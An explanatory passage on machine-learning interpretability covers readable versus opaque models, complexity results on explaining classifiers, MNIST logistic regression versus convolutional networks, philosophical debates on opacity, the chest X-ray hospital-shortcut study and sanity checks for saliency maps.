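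*The Standard Interpretable Model*, from June 2026, goes further and calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design". It assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and sets three conditions. The model must use concepts as the user does, so if the user thinks an apple has become bigger, the model's value for size must rise. The prediction must depend only on these shared concepts, so turning the apple upside down should make no difference if it changes none of them. The model may combine concepts only in ways the user can follow, such as weighted sums. The paper expresses each condition as a symmetry, a change that must preserve some property of the model, and derives constraints that developers can add to training or build into the model. Language models designed this way matched the performance of comparable opaque ones.

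How much a user gains from such a model depends on whether it may use information outside the shared vocabulary. If it may not, accuracy can suffer when the vocabulary is too small. If it may, the third condition alone guarantees little, because it allows an arbitrary learned function to choose the weights. That function could, for example, use one set of weights for red apples and another for green ones even though colour is not a shared concept. A person could then read each weighted sum but not necessarily the function that chooses its weights.

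### Two ways of grasping a model

The rule list lacks the properties that make a linear model easy to follow. Its prediction for a man with no prior offences jumps from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday. The prediction also doesn't move in one direction with age. For a woman with two prior offences, it is "no arrest" at 20, "arrest" at 22 and "no arrest" again at 24. Yet most people would find the list easier to read than a logistic regression.

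Räz explains this by distinguishing two ways of grasping a model. People grasp a linear model through the form of its equation. Each feature contributes separately, and a given change in the input has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves in one place knows how it behaves everywhere else. For a logistic regression, such as the invented diabetes model, this is true of the log-odds.

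People understand a decision tree by seeing how it divides the whole population into groups and looking up the prediction for each group. What they learn about one group doesn't carry over to the next. For example, turning 21 changes the prediction for a man with no prior offences, but not for a man with five, whose prediction stays at "arrest". Räz discusses trees that predict numbers, but the account also fits the CORELS list, since any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree.

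The odd result for women with two prior offences shows the advantage of being able to see how the rule list divides people. A reader can find the result by going through the groups, then ask whether it reflects anything real. There may simply have been too few women aged 18 to 20 with two or three prior offences to justify a separate rule.

Räz looked for a mathematical property shared by linear models and small trees that could explain why both are readable. Linearity, continuity and monotonicity all fail, because a small tree can lack all three. The only functions in both families are constants, which give the same prediction for everybody. Trees are also readable only while they are small. A tree with no size limit can fit any finite data set perfectly, but it is then too large for anyone to understand how it divides the cases.

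Some methods mix the two approaches. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) build a prediction from straight pieces that start or stop at chosen values of a feature, and may multiply pieces for different features. To keep the model simple, the method penalises additional variables and splits. Räz points out that no theory determines how to weigh variables against splits, so the analyst has to choose.

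### Four dimensions

Räz derives four dimensions of interpretability from these cases. A model becomes harder to understand as it gets more inputs, as it grows larger, as the effects of individual features become less linear, and as features interact in more complex ways.

| Model | Inputs | Size | Non-linearity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diabetes model | 2 | 3 numbers | None in log-odds | None in log-odds |
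| CORELS rule list | 3 | 3 rules and a default | Sudden jumps | Age with sex, age with prior offences |
| COMPAS | 137 | Few terms, but many items in the subscales | Apparently curved in age | None between the terms, according to the documentation |
| Large image network | Thousands of pixels | Often millions of weights | Strong | Many pixels at once |

The image network is worst in every column, and Räz says the same of deep networks in general. The other models are harder to rank. The rule list has interactions and the diabetes model has none, but the list's interactions are simple yes-or-no conditions that people handle easily. Generalised additive models allow complicated curves for single features but no interactions, while MARS allows some interactions but only simple curves. Räz therefore doubts that one could combine the four dimensions into a single score, though he thinks it is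 clear enough in each case what people understand about a model and how.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Computer scientists have also found that there is no single ranking of models by interpretability when they study computers instead of human readers. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) count one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer a given question about it with less work. The models they consider have only yes-or-no inputs and outputs, written as 1 and 0. Their linear models add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, as a logistic regression does when it classifies everyone above a certain probability as high-risk. Their decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin.

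One of their questions is which inputs form the smallest set that fixes the answer, whatever values the other inputs take. Suppose a linear model has weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, and all four inputs are 1. The sum is 11, so the answer is yes. Fixing only the first input isn't enough, because the other three could all be 0, and 5 is below the threshold. No other single input is enough either, because the other weights are smaller. Fixing the first two guarantees at least 8, so the smallest set has two members.

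In general, a computer can sort the inputs by how much the sum would fall if each changed, then fix them in that order until the answer is certain. If the two most important inputs are not enough, no other pair can be, because fixing any other pair guarantees a sum no higher. With 40 inputs, this takes at most 40 checks, whereas trying every subset would take about a trillion.

The same order shows the fewest inputs that must change to reverse the answer. Changing the first input to 0 leaves a sum of 6, which is still a yes. Changing the second to 0 as well lowers the sum to 3, which is a no, so two changes are needed.

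We can also ask how many of the possible cases lead to a yes once some inputs are known. If the first input is 1, the other three can take eight combinations of values, and all except 0, 0, 0 reach the threshold, so the answer is seven. Sorting doesn't help here. In general, the question amounts to counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, and nobody knows a fast exact method for that.

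In the table below, "easy" means that a method can solve the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no such method exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
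| Does a given set of inputs fix the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set that fixes the answer? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| How many completions lead to a yes? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

These results largely support the common belief that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Every question is harder to answer for networks than for decision diagrams, and every question except counting is harder for networks than for linear models. Even for counting, a computer can efficiently approximate the answer for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for networks. Neither linear models nor decision diagrams are easier overall. Barceló and colleagues also proved that, under a further conjecture and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

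### What later work adds

The questions above are mostly about one case at a time, but Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, also ask for the smallest set of inputs that fixes the answer in every case. For linear models, this global question is hard, though the single-case question is easy. In the example, the input with weight 1 matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 5. This is easy to check with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but with hundreds of large weights it becomes the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem. For decision trees, the global question is easy and the single-case question is hard. A single case can have exponentially many minimal sets, but the model as a whole has only one. For neural networks, the global question is also easier than the single-case question, but it is still hard.

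Combining readable models can make these questions much harder to answer. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that the questions become hard as soon as two linear models vote together. For several kinds of explanation, a small number of decision trees can vote together without making the questions hard. If there are many models, the questions are hard even when each model is tiny.

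Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) report in *Additive Models Explained* that finding the smallest set of features that fixes an additive model's answer is easy if every feature has only a few possible values. With continuous features, it is still easy for smooth curves but hard if small neural networks or groups of boosted trees produce the curves, even though graphs of the curves look equally readable in all these cases.

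In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) require a set of inputs to fix the answer only with some chosen probability, rather than with certainty. For a single case, fixing more inputs can then lower that probability. Suppose the inputs in the example are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the sum is 5 and the answer is no. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, half of them give a no, but only one in eight does once the first input is fixed at 1. Averaged over all cases, however, fixing the first input raises the chance of keeping the answer from 50 to 78 percent. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when more inputs are fixed, so an algorithm can start with all the inputs and drop them one by one as long as the average stays high enough. If the probabilities come from a fixed data set, this is fast even for neural networks, while the single-case problem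 remains hard. No input can be dropped from the resulting set without the average falling too low, though a smaller set may exist.

### What worst-case hardness does not show

The hardness results describe how the work grows with size for the most difficult models in a class, so they don't show that a particular model is difficult. Finding the smallest set that fixes an answer is hard for decision trees in general, but the CORELS list distinguishes only three age groups, two sexes and three ranges of prior offences. That makes 18 kinds of people, few enough to check by hand. Finding the best rule list is also hard in the worst case, but CORELS did it for Broward County in under a minute.

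A person may be unable to understand a model even when a computer can easily answer questions about it. A linear model with a million inputs does well in the table, although nobody could take it in. Barceló and colleagues don't offer their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability, and they note that the ranking depends on the questions chosen. The questions also concern only the model's answers, so an efficient method for answering them would not reveal that asthma patients in the pneumonia data had received intensive care.

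The theory also assumes that whoever asks the question has the model. If COMPAS is roughly as simple as its documentation suggests, a computer with the weights could quickly find the few inputs that determine whether a defendant counts as high-risk. The defendant's lawyer can't do this without the weights.

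## Handwritten digits: how a convolutional network differs from a logistic regression

The developers of a neural network have all its weights, but they usually can't put into words what it does with an image. Handwritten digits help show why, because a logistic regression and a convolutional network can both learn to recognize them from the same pixels. The usual data set is MNIST, which has 70,000 digits written by American census employees and high-school students. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a model gets 784 features, each the brightness of one pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The digits are white on a black background.

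### One weight for each pixel

The logistic regressions so far had two possible outcomes. With ten digits, the model computes ten weighted sums of the pixels, s0 to s9, and turns them into ten probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a 3, for example, is

p3 = exp(s3) / (exp(s0) + exp(s1) + ... + exp(s9))

Each digit's sum has 784 weights and a constant, so the ten sums have 7,850 parameters in all. The log odds between two digits is the difference between their sums. For example, log(p3 / p8) = s3 − s8.

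Suppose a pixel in the upper left, where an 8 has ink and a 3 has a gap, has a weight of −0.6 in the sum for 3 and +0.5 in the sum for 8. Turning this pixel from black to white changes the log-odds of a 3 against an 8 by −1.1, which divides the odds by three. The effect is the same whatever the values of the other 783 pixels.

Each weight corresponds to one pixel, so a person can draw the 784 weights for a digit as a picture, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative. The picture for 0 shows a rough ring of positive weights around a negative centre. Ink in the centre counts against a 0 because the middle of a 0 is nearly always empty and many other digits have a stroke there. The picture for 3 shows the curves of a 3. Ten such pictures and ten constants describe the whole model.

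The weights in each picture show what separates a digit from the other nine, so the picture may not look exactly like the digit. The weight on a single pixel is less informative than the whole picture. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so training can move weight from one to the next with little effect on the predictions, as with the two similar blood tests.

A logistic regression classifies about 92 percent of new digits correctly. It doesn't do better partly because each of its weights is tied to one pixel. If somebody writes a 1 four pixels further to the right, the ink falls on different weights and the sum for 1 may drop, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

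### One filter on a small patch

A convolutional network starts with filters, which are small grids of weights that it slides across the image. Here is a patch of 24 pixels containing part of a bright, nearly vertical stroke:

0 0 0 1 1 0  
0 0 1 1 0 0  
0 0 1 1 0 0  
0 0 1 1 0 0

And here is a filter with nine weights:

−1 0 1  
−1 0 1  
−1 0 1

The filter begins in the top left corner, where it covers the first three pixels of the first three rows. The network multiplies each pixel by the weight in the same position and adds up the nine products. Seven of the products are 0 and two are 1, so the sum is 2. Training also gives each filter a constant to add, which is 0 here. Then the filter moves one pixel to the right and the network repeats the calculation, which now gives 3. The patch has room for the filter in eight positions, and the results are

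2 3 −1 −3  
3 3 −3 −3

This filter subtracts the brightness on its left from the brightness on its right. It therefore gives a high number at the left edge of a bright stroke and a negative number at the right edge. In the next step the network sets the negative numbers to zero:

2 3 0 0  
3 3 0 0

A second filter with the signs reversed would pick up the right edge instead.

The last step is pooling. The network divides the results into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the highest number in each, which leaves 3 and 0, meaning there is a left edge somewhere in the left half of the patch and none in the right half. Pooling loses the edge's exact position, which makes the network more tolerant of shifts. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, the first number is still 3, though the second also rises to 3 because the edge reaches into the next block.

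The network then repeats these steps on the results. A filter in the second layer slides over the outputs of all the first-layer filters at once, so it can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge above a horizontal one. In a real network, the numbers in the filters start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good.

### Counting the parameters

A small network for MNIST might have eight filters in its first layer. Each has nine weights and a constant, so the layer has 80 parameters. Each filter fits into the image in 26 × 26 positions, and pooling reduces its results to a 13 × 13 grid. The second layer might have 16 filters. Each has nine weights for each of the eight grids from the first layer, plus a constant, so it has 73 parameters and the layer has 1,168. Another round of pooling leaves 16 grids of 5 × 5, or 400 numbers. The last layer is an ordinary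 ten-digit logistic regression on these 400 numbers, with 4,010 parameters.

| | Logistic regression on pixels | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7,850 | 5,258 |
| Multiplications for one image | 7,840 | 192,064 |
| Time by hand, at ten seconds each | 22 hours | 22 days |
| Digits read correctly | About 92% | 98 to 99% |

The network has a third fewer parameters than the logistic regression, so its opacity can't come from their number alone. It needs far more multiplications because it reuses its weights. Each weight in the logistic regression applies to one pixel, but each weight in the network's first layer multiplies 676 pixels in every image, so nobody can lay out the network's weights as a picture of a digit.

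### Two pixels and the word "contrast"

A much smaller network shows what happens to the idea of a coefficient. It has two pixels, x1 and x2, and two filters, one that subtracts the second pixel from the first and one that does the reverse. The network sets negative results to zero and adds up what is left:

f = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

When x1 is 0.9 and x2 is 0.2, the first term is 0.7 and the second is 0, so f is 0.7. Raising x1 to 0.95 raises f to 0.75. When x1 is 0.2 and x2 is 0.9, f is again 0.7, but raising x1 by the same amount, to 0.25, lowers f to 0.65. No single coefficient for x1 could describe its effect on the output in both cases.

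If all combinations of brightness are equally likely, the linear model that best fits f gives both pixels a coefficient of zero and always predicts 1/3. For every case in which a brighter x1 raises f, there is a mirror-image case in which it lowers f, and the two cancel out. Someone who read these coefficients would conclude that neither pixel matters, although f depends only on these two pixels.

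Yet the function has a plain description: it is the contrast between the two pixels, or how much they differ in brightness. Anyone who knows this can tell that swapping the pixels or brightening both by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The description is short because it refers to the edge between the pixels rather than to each pixel separately. A modeller who had thought of contrast beforehand could have calculated it and given it to a linear model as a feature with a single coefficient.

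The digit network can set a number to zero in 7,344 places. For any one image, some of these numbers are positive and the rest are zero, and pooling then keeps only the highest number in each block. As long as the same numbers are zero and pooling keeps numbers from the same positions, the ten final sums are weighted sums of the pixels plus constants, just as in the logistic regression. A different image usually changes which numbers are zero or which ones pooling keeps, and this changes the weights. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels a network's output is said to respond to most, typically show these local weights. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton warns that such a map may change greatly when a single pixel changes, whereas a linear model describes the relation between inputs and outputs everywhere.

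With two pixels there are only two possible sets of weights, 1 and −1 or −1 and 1, and the word "contrast" covers both. The digit network can have an enormous number of sets, and anyone describing it has to find words that cover them. The training images were labeled with the right digits but not with edges, loops or corners, so if a filter responds to one of these, someone has to notice it, name it and check that the name fits. Some filters may respond to patterns that nobody has a word for.

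Scientists met a similar problem in computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its user would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no way of recognising turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already had the concept of temperature. But some simulations of many interacting agents produce new large-scale patterns, and Humphreys notes that people then have to introduce new descriptions for them.

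### Features that nobody chose by hand

To make a logistic regression classify digits as well as the network does, a modeller would probably have to prepare better features, such as the digit's slant, width or number of closed loops. Each of these choices can go wrong. For example, some people close the top of a 4 and others leave it open, and a hastily written 0 may have a gap. A reader of the finished model sees a coefficient for loops but not the features that the modeller tried and dropped.

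The convolutional network needs none of these decisions. It takes raw pixels as input and learns during training which patterns to look for. This is an advantage in transparency as well as accuracy, because everybody knows what the brightness of a pixel is, while the meaning of a processed feature can be unclear.

The convolutional network still depends on some of the modeller's choices, such as using eight filters of three by three pixels and pooling. By using sliding filters, the modeller also assumes that a pattern is worth detecting in the same way wherever it appears. This works well for strokes, but position still matters for telling a 6 from a 9, so the last layer has separate weights for different parts of the image. Even the pixels are not entirely raw, since the makers of MNIST had scaled all the digits to a similar size and centred them.

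Features learned in training are also harder to question than features a person chose. A modeller who counted loops can explain why she did, but nobody decided what the fifth filter should look like. With different random starting weights, it would probably have come out differently, much as Breiman's small network reached many different solutions on the same data. A network also has no list of features to check, like the one in the flu example, where an analyst could see that age was missing. If the network relies on something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the pen, people have to discover this by studying or testing it.

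### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Neither digit model is easily simulatable. A patient person could get through the logistic regression in a few working days, while the network would take months. But this difference is one of degree and depends on the size of the models. Lipton points out that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with very many inputs. The two-pixel network is a good example, since anyone can calculate it in their head.

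The models differ most in decomposability. A single input pixel has a clear but not very interesting meaning in both. In the logistic regression, each weight also has its own meaning, because it measures how strongly ink at one pixel counts for or against one digit. In the network, a person may be able to recognise a first-layer filter as an edge detector. But a second-layer filter consists of 72 weights applied to the outputs of first-layer filters, so nobody can interpret it without first interpreting those filters.

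The digit example complicates Lipton's argument in favour of networks, which compared them with linear models on heavily processed features. On raw pixels, the logistic regression is clearly more decomposable than the network, but it misreads about 8 digits in 100, while the network misreads 1 or 2. Processed features might close most of that gap, but the logistic regression would then lose the clear inputs that made it easy to interpret.

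The logistic regression also has more algorithmic transparency. Its error has no false low points where training could get stuck. Its best weights are not unique, because the corner pixels are black in every training image and their weights don't affect the error. A small penalty on large weights, like the one in the elastic net, removes this ambiguity by setting those weights to zero. The network has no comparable guarantee, and even a single solution can be written in many ways. Reordering the eight filters in the first layer and the 16 in the second, with the later weights reordered to match, gives about 8 × 10^17 versions of the network that all compute the same function.

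### Whether every step matters

A computer can print every multiplication that led the network to classify an image as a 3. Whether the network is still opaque depends on what opacity means, and most philosophers start from Humphreys's definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of it that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know all of those elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which perform too many calculations for any group of people to go through in practice.

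The definition doesn't say which elements matter. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, shows that this causes trouble whether one divides the process into large or small steps. The digit network has five large steps: two rounds of filtering, two of pooling and a final sum. Anyone can look at the result of each, so the network would not be opaque on this division. If the steps are instead its 192,064 multiplications, it is doubtful that each one matters, since people trust scientific instruments without knowing every detail of how they work.

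As Beisbart summarizes it, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's revised definition counts a process as opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) includes time in the definition, so that a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't follow its steps soon enough. By that standard, both models are opaque in a post office, where 22 days of arithmetic for the convolutional network and 22 hours for the logistic regression are both too slow.

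Checking the arithmetic would only confirm that the computer had multiplied correctly, which hardly anyone doubts. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results come about. This fits the digit models better. People who have seen the ten weight pictures understand a good deal about why the logistic regression takes a ring of ink for a 0, even if they haven't checked any of the multiplications. With the network, they may check every multiplication and still understand very little about why it gives the results it does.

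### A trace as an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the full calculation is nevertheless an explanation. They rely partly on Carl Hempel's theory that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. They apply it to an 18-layer convolutional network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The premises are the network's structure and weights, the pixel values of one mammogram, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The category it chose follows from these premises, so on Hempel's theory they explain it.

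The number of premises makes no difference to this argument. If a magnet makes a steel ball roll across a table, one can explain the movement with a simple law about magnets and iron, or with several detailed laws of force and motion together with the friction and the starting distance. The longer explanation is harder to understand, but it still implies that the ball will move. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that making an explanation more complex never makes the phenomenon less explainable. They reach the same conclusion for three other theories of explanation, two of which are about causes and mechanisms.

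Complexity can, however, prevent understanding, which depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people understand better. One way is to explain fewer cases. They imagine a network that has learned to remove the minus sign from negative numbers. For positive inputs alone, the rule is simply that the output equals the input. Similarly, the two-pixel network's f is x1 − x2 whenever the first pixel is brighter. Another way is to replace the network with a decision tree that gives nearly the same outputs, but in practice an accurate tree tends to be very large, and a smaller one is less accurate. A third way is to restate the same function in more familiar terms. Replacing the formula for f with "the difference in brightness" loses no accuracy.

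On this view, people who ask for an explanation of the digit network already have one and are asking for an interpretation. This is a useful description of the problem, because more information about the weights would not supply what is missing. But it also moves all the difficulty into the second step, interpretation, and nobody has a restatement of the digit network as good as "contrast".

### Objections from laws and from unity

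Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel did not accept a finite collection of particular facts as a law, and the weights of one trained network are facts about one object built for one purpose. This objection to using Hempel's theory is fair but not decisive, because the weights determine an output for every possible image and so are more than a record of past cases. But they describe only this network, and retraining would change them.

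Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings would give equivalent results. That is true of someone who sees only the outputs, but a developer can open the file, read the weights, and see which of the 8 × 10^17 equivalent arrangements the network uses.

He is more helpful when he proposes dropping the word "explanation" and asking whether people understand a model well enough to use it, for example by correctly saying what would happen if the input were different. Someone with the trace for one image can't do this for other images, and someone with all the weights can do it only by running the network again for each new question. Erasmus and colleagues themselves mention a stricter condition from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who thinks scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its typical consequences without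 exact calculation. People who know that f is contrast meet this condition, but people who have only the formula may not.

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts what Erasmus and colleagues say about their four theories but points to a fifth on which complexity matters. According to Philip Kitcher, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, tides and cannonballs. The mammogram network needs a huge number of premises to derive conclusions about breast tissue alone, so on Kitcher's theory it explains badly or not at all. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations". They add that unity is a property of whole theories, and that AI research has some unity because the same training methods and network designs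 serve many tasks.

Both sides agree that the better question is in what sense a network is explainable, not whether it is. The reply about shared methods is weaker than the rest. Thousands of networks learn by the same procedure, which helps explain how this one got its weights but not why it classified a particular 3 as an 8.

The causal theories also have critics. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* treats trained models primarily as mathematical functions, and cites Erasmus and colleagues' description of a medical network as an example of the tendency to think otherwise. Even a correct causal account might answer the wrong question. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Against Interpretability* compares receiving such an explanation to asking people why they gave a certain answer and hearing how their neurons were firing.

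Suppose the network classifies a customer's handwritten 3 as an 8, and there is a smudge in the gap on the left. The customer wants to know whether the smudge caused the error, which is hard to tell from the 192,064 correct multiplications in the trace. An engineer can test this without reading any weights by erasing the smudge from the image and running the network again. If the answer changes to 3, the customer has a usable reason for the error.

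## Chest X-rays: explaining a convolutional network from outside

The engineer who erased the smudge didn't need to look at the digit network's weights to find out why it had misread a 3. Researchers can study medical networks from outside in a similar way, by changing the images, the training data or the hospital and comparing the results. A 2018 study of this kind showed that networks trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise hospitals.

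### X-rays from three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources.

| Source | Images | Patients | Images labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
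| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's high rate has two likely causes. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its images were also labeled by broader criteria. Software assigned the labels based on radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it labeled an image as pneumonia if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

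The researchers used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with almost seven million parameters, already trained to classify ordinary photographs. They trained one copy on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and held out a fifth of the patients for testing. For pneumonia, they used the Indiana images only for testing. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUCs).

| Trained on | New patients from the same source | The other large source | Indiana |
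|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

In three of the five outside tests, the network did significantly worse than on new patients from its own source. The two exceptions tested the single-source networks on Indiana images. Only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so the tests could easily have missed a real drop.

The score of 0.931 is odd, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Each score is an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. In the pooled data, about 91 percent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80 percent of those without it came from the NIH. A model can therefore rank most pairs correctly by placing every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image,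 without using any signs of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that such a model would have an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, it would do no better than chance.

The network trained on both sources still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, but a hospital that bought it because of the 0.931 would have greatly overestimated how well it would perform.

### How the researchers found the shortcut

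A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95 percent of the images from NIH, 99.98 percent from Mount Sinai and 95.6 percent from Indiana.

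Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1 percent compared with 32.8 percent in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

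To see which parts of an X-ray revealed the hospital, Zech and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 49 regions and applied the last step of the hospital-detecting network to each region separately. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. The corners were especially informative, because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, since most other regions also revealed it. They suspect the network was also detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

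This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test that, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each large source. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
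|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the same hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the shortcut, although Zech and colleagues could not establish which image details the networks relied on.

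### No coefficient to object to

In the Pittsburgh project, asthma was a named input, so doctors who knew the disease could object to its coefficient. The X-ray networks took pixels as input and had no input called "hospital". None of their seven million parameters stood for Mount Sinai, so a radiologist who read them all would have found nothing to object to.

If someone had instead fitted a logistic regression to the NIH and Mount Sinai data with the hospital as its only feature, the coefficient for Mount Sinai would have been about 3.75, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 43. Any doctor would have asked why the hospital mattered so much. But a logistic regression on raw pixels might also have hidden the shortcut by spreading it over thousands of small weights.

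The Pittsburgh researchers could fix their model by setting one coefficient to zero. The obvious fix for the network is to balance the training data and retrain, which works only for a shortcut that somebody has already thought of.

### From a gradient to a saliency map

Developers who can't read a network's weights often turn to saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examines several ways of making them. The simplest uses the gradient. A computer takes the network's score S for a class, such as pneumonia, before it becomes a probability. For each pixel x, it calculates ∂S/∂x, which is how fast S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. It can do this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, and it then colours each pixel according to the result.

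For a linear model, the gradient is the coefficients, so the digit-reading logistic regression has the same map for every image. The two-pixel contrast network's map depends on which pixel is brighter. The X-ray network has far more units that can switch between zero and a positive value, so a doctor who has studied the map for one patient can't assume it applies to the next.

Even for a single image, the gradient describes only small changes. Suppose a network's output is 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x). As pixel x brightens from 0, the output rises until x is 0.5 and then stays at 1. At x = 0.8 the gradient is zero, so the map would mark the pixel as irrelevant, but blacking it out would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of images between a black one and the real one, then multiplying the average by the pixel's brightness.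 Here the average is 1.25, and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, which is the full effect of the pixel.

Other methods change the calculation. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at each layer as it works backward through the network. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, so it marks broad regions.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when those weights are replaced. They ran this test on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing.

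In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the images of digits and clothes and trained networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. As a medical comparison, they write that if an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses of CT scans are randomly reassigned, it doesn't show how scans relate to diagnoses.

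| Method | After random weights | After shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still marked |

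Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also produced the same map when the weights were random. A person could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network.

The bird stays visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. In a picture of a digit, the background pixels are 0, so the product is 0 there, and even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit. Guided backpropagation gave maps much like those of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. People who see a neatly outlined object may take the outline as the reason for the classification.

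A method that fails these tests can't help anyone find a fault like the hospital shortcut, because its maps would look much the same for a faulty network and a sound one. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, notes that guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM had done well on other measures of quality.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation marked the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. The paper also points out that the correct map is generally unknown.

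Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new image classifier's maps changed greatly when its weights were random, and cites this as a sign that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". This claim is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong region.

A map that marks the right region may still mislead. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, notes that if a map highlights a shovel, people assume that the network recognised a shovel, when it may have responded to the colour or the shape. This is a serious problem for the X-rays, because most regions of an image revealed which hospital it came from. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the network had found pneumonia there or had picked up traces of Mount Sinai's image processing. The metal token was easier to spot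 as a misleading cue because it obviously has nothing to do with disease.

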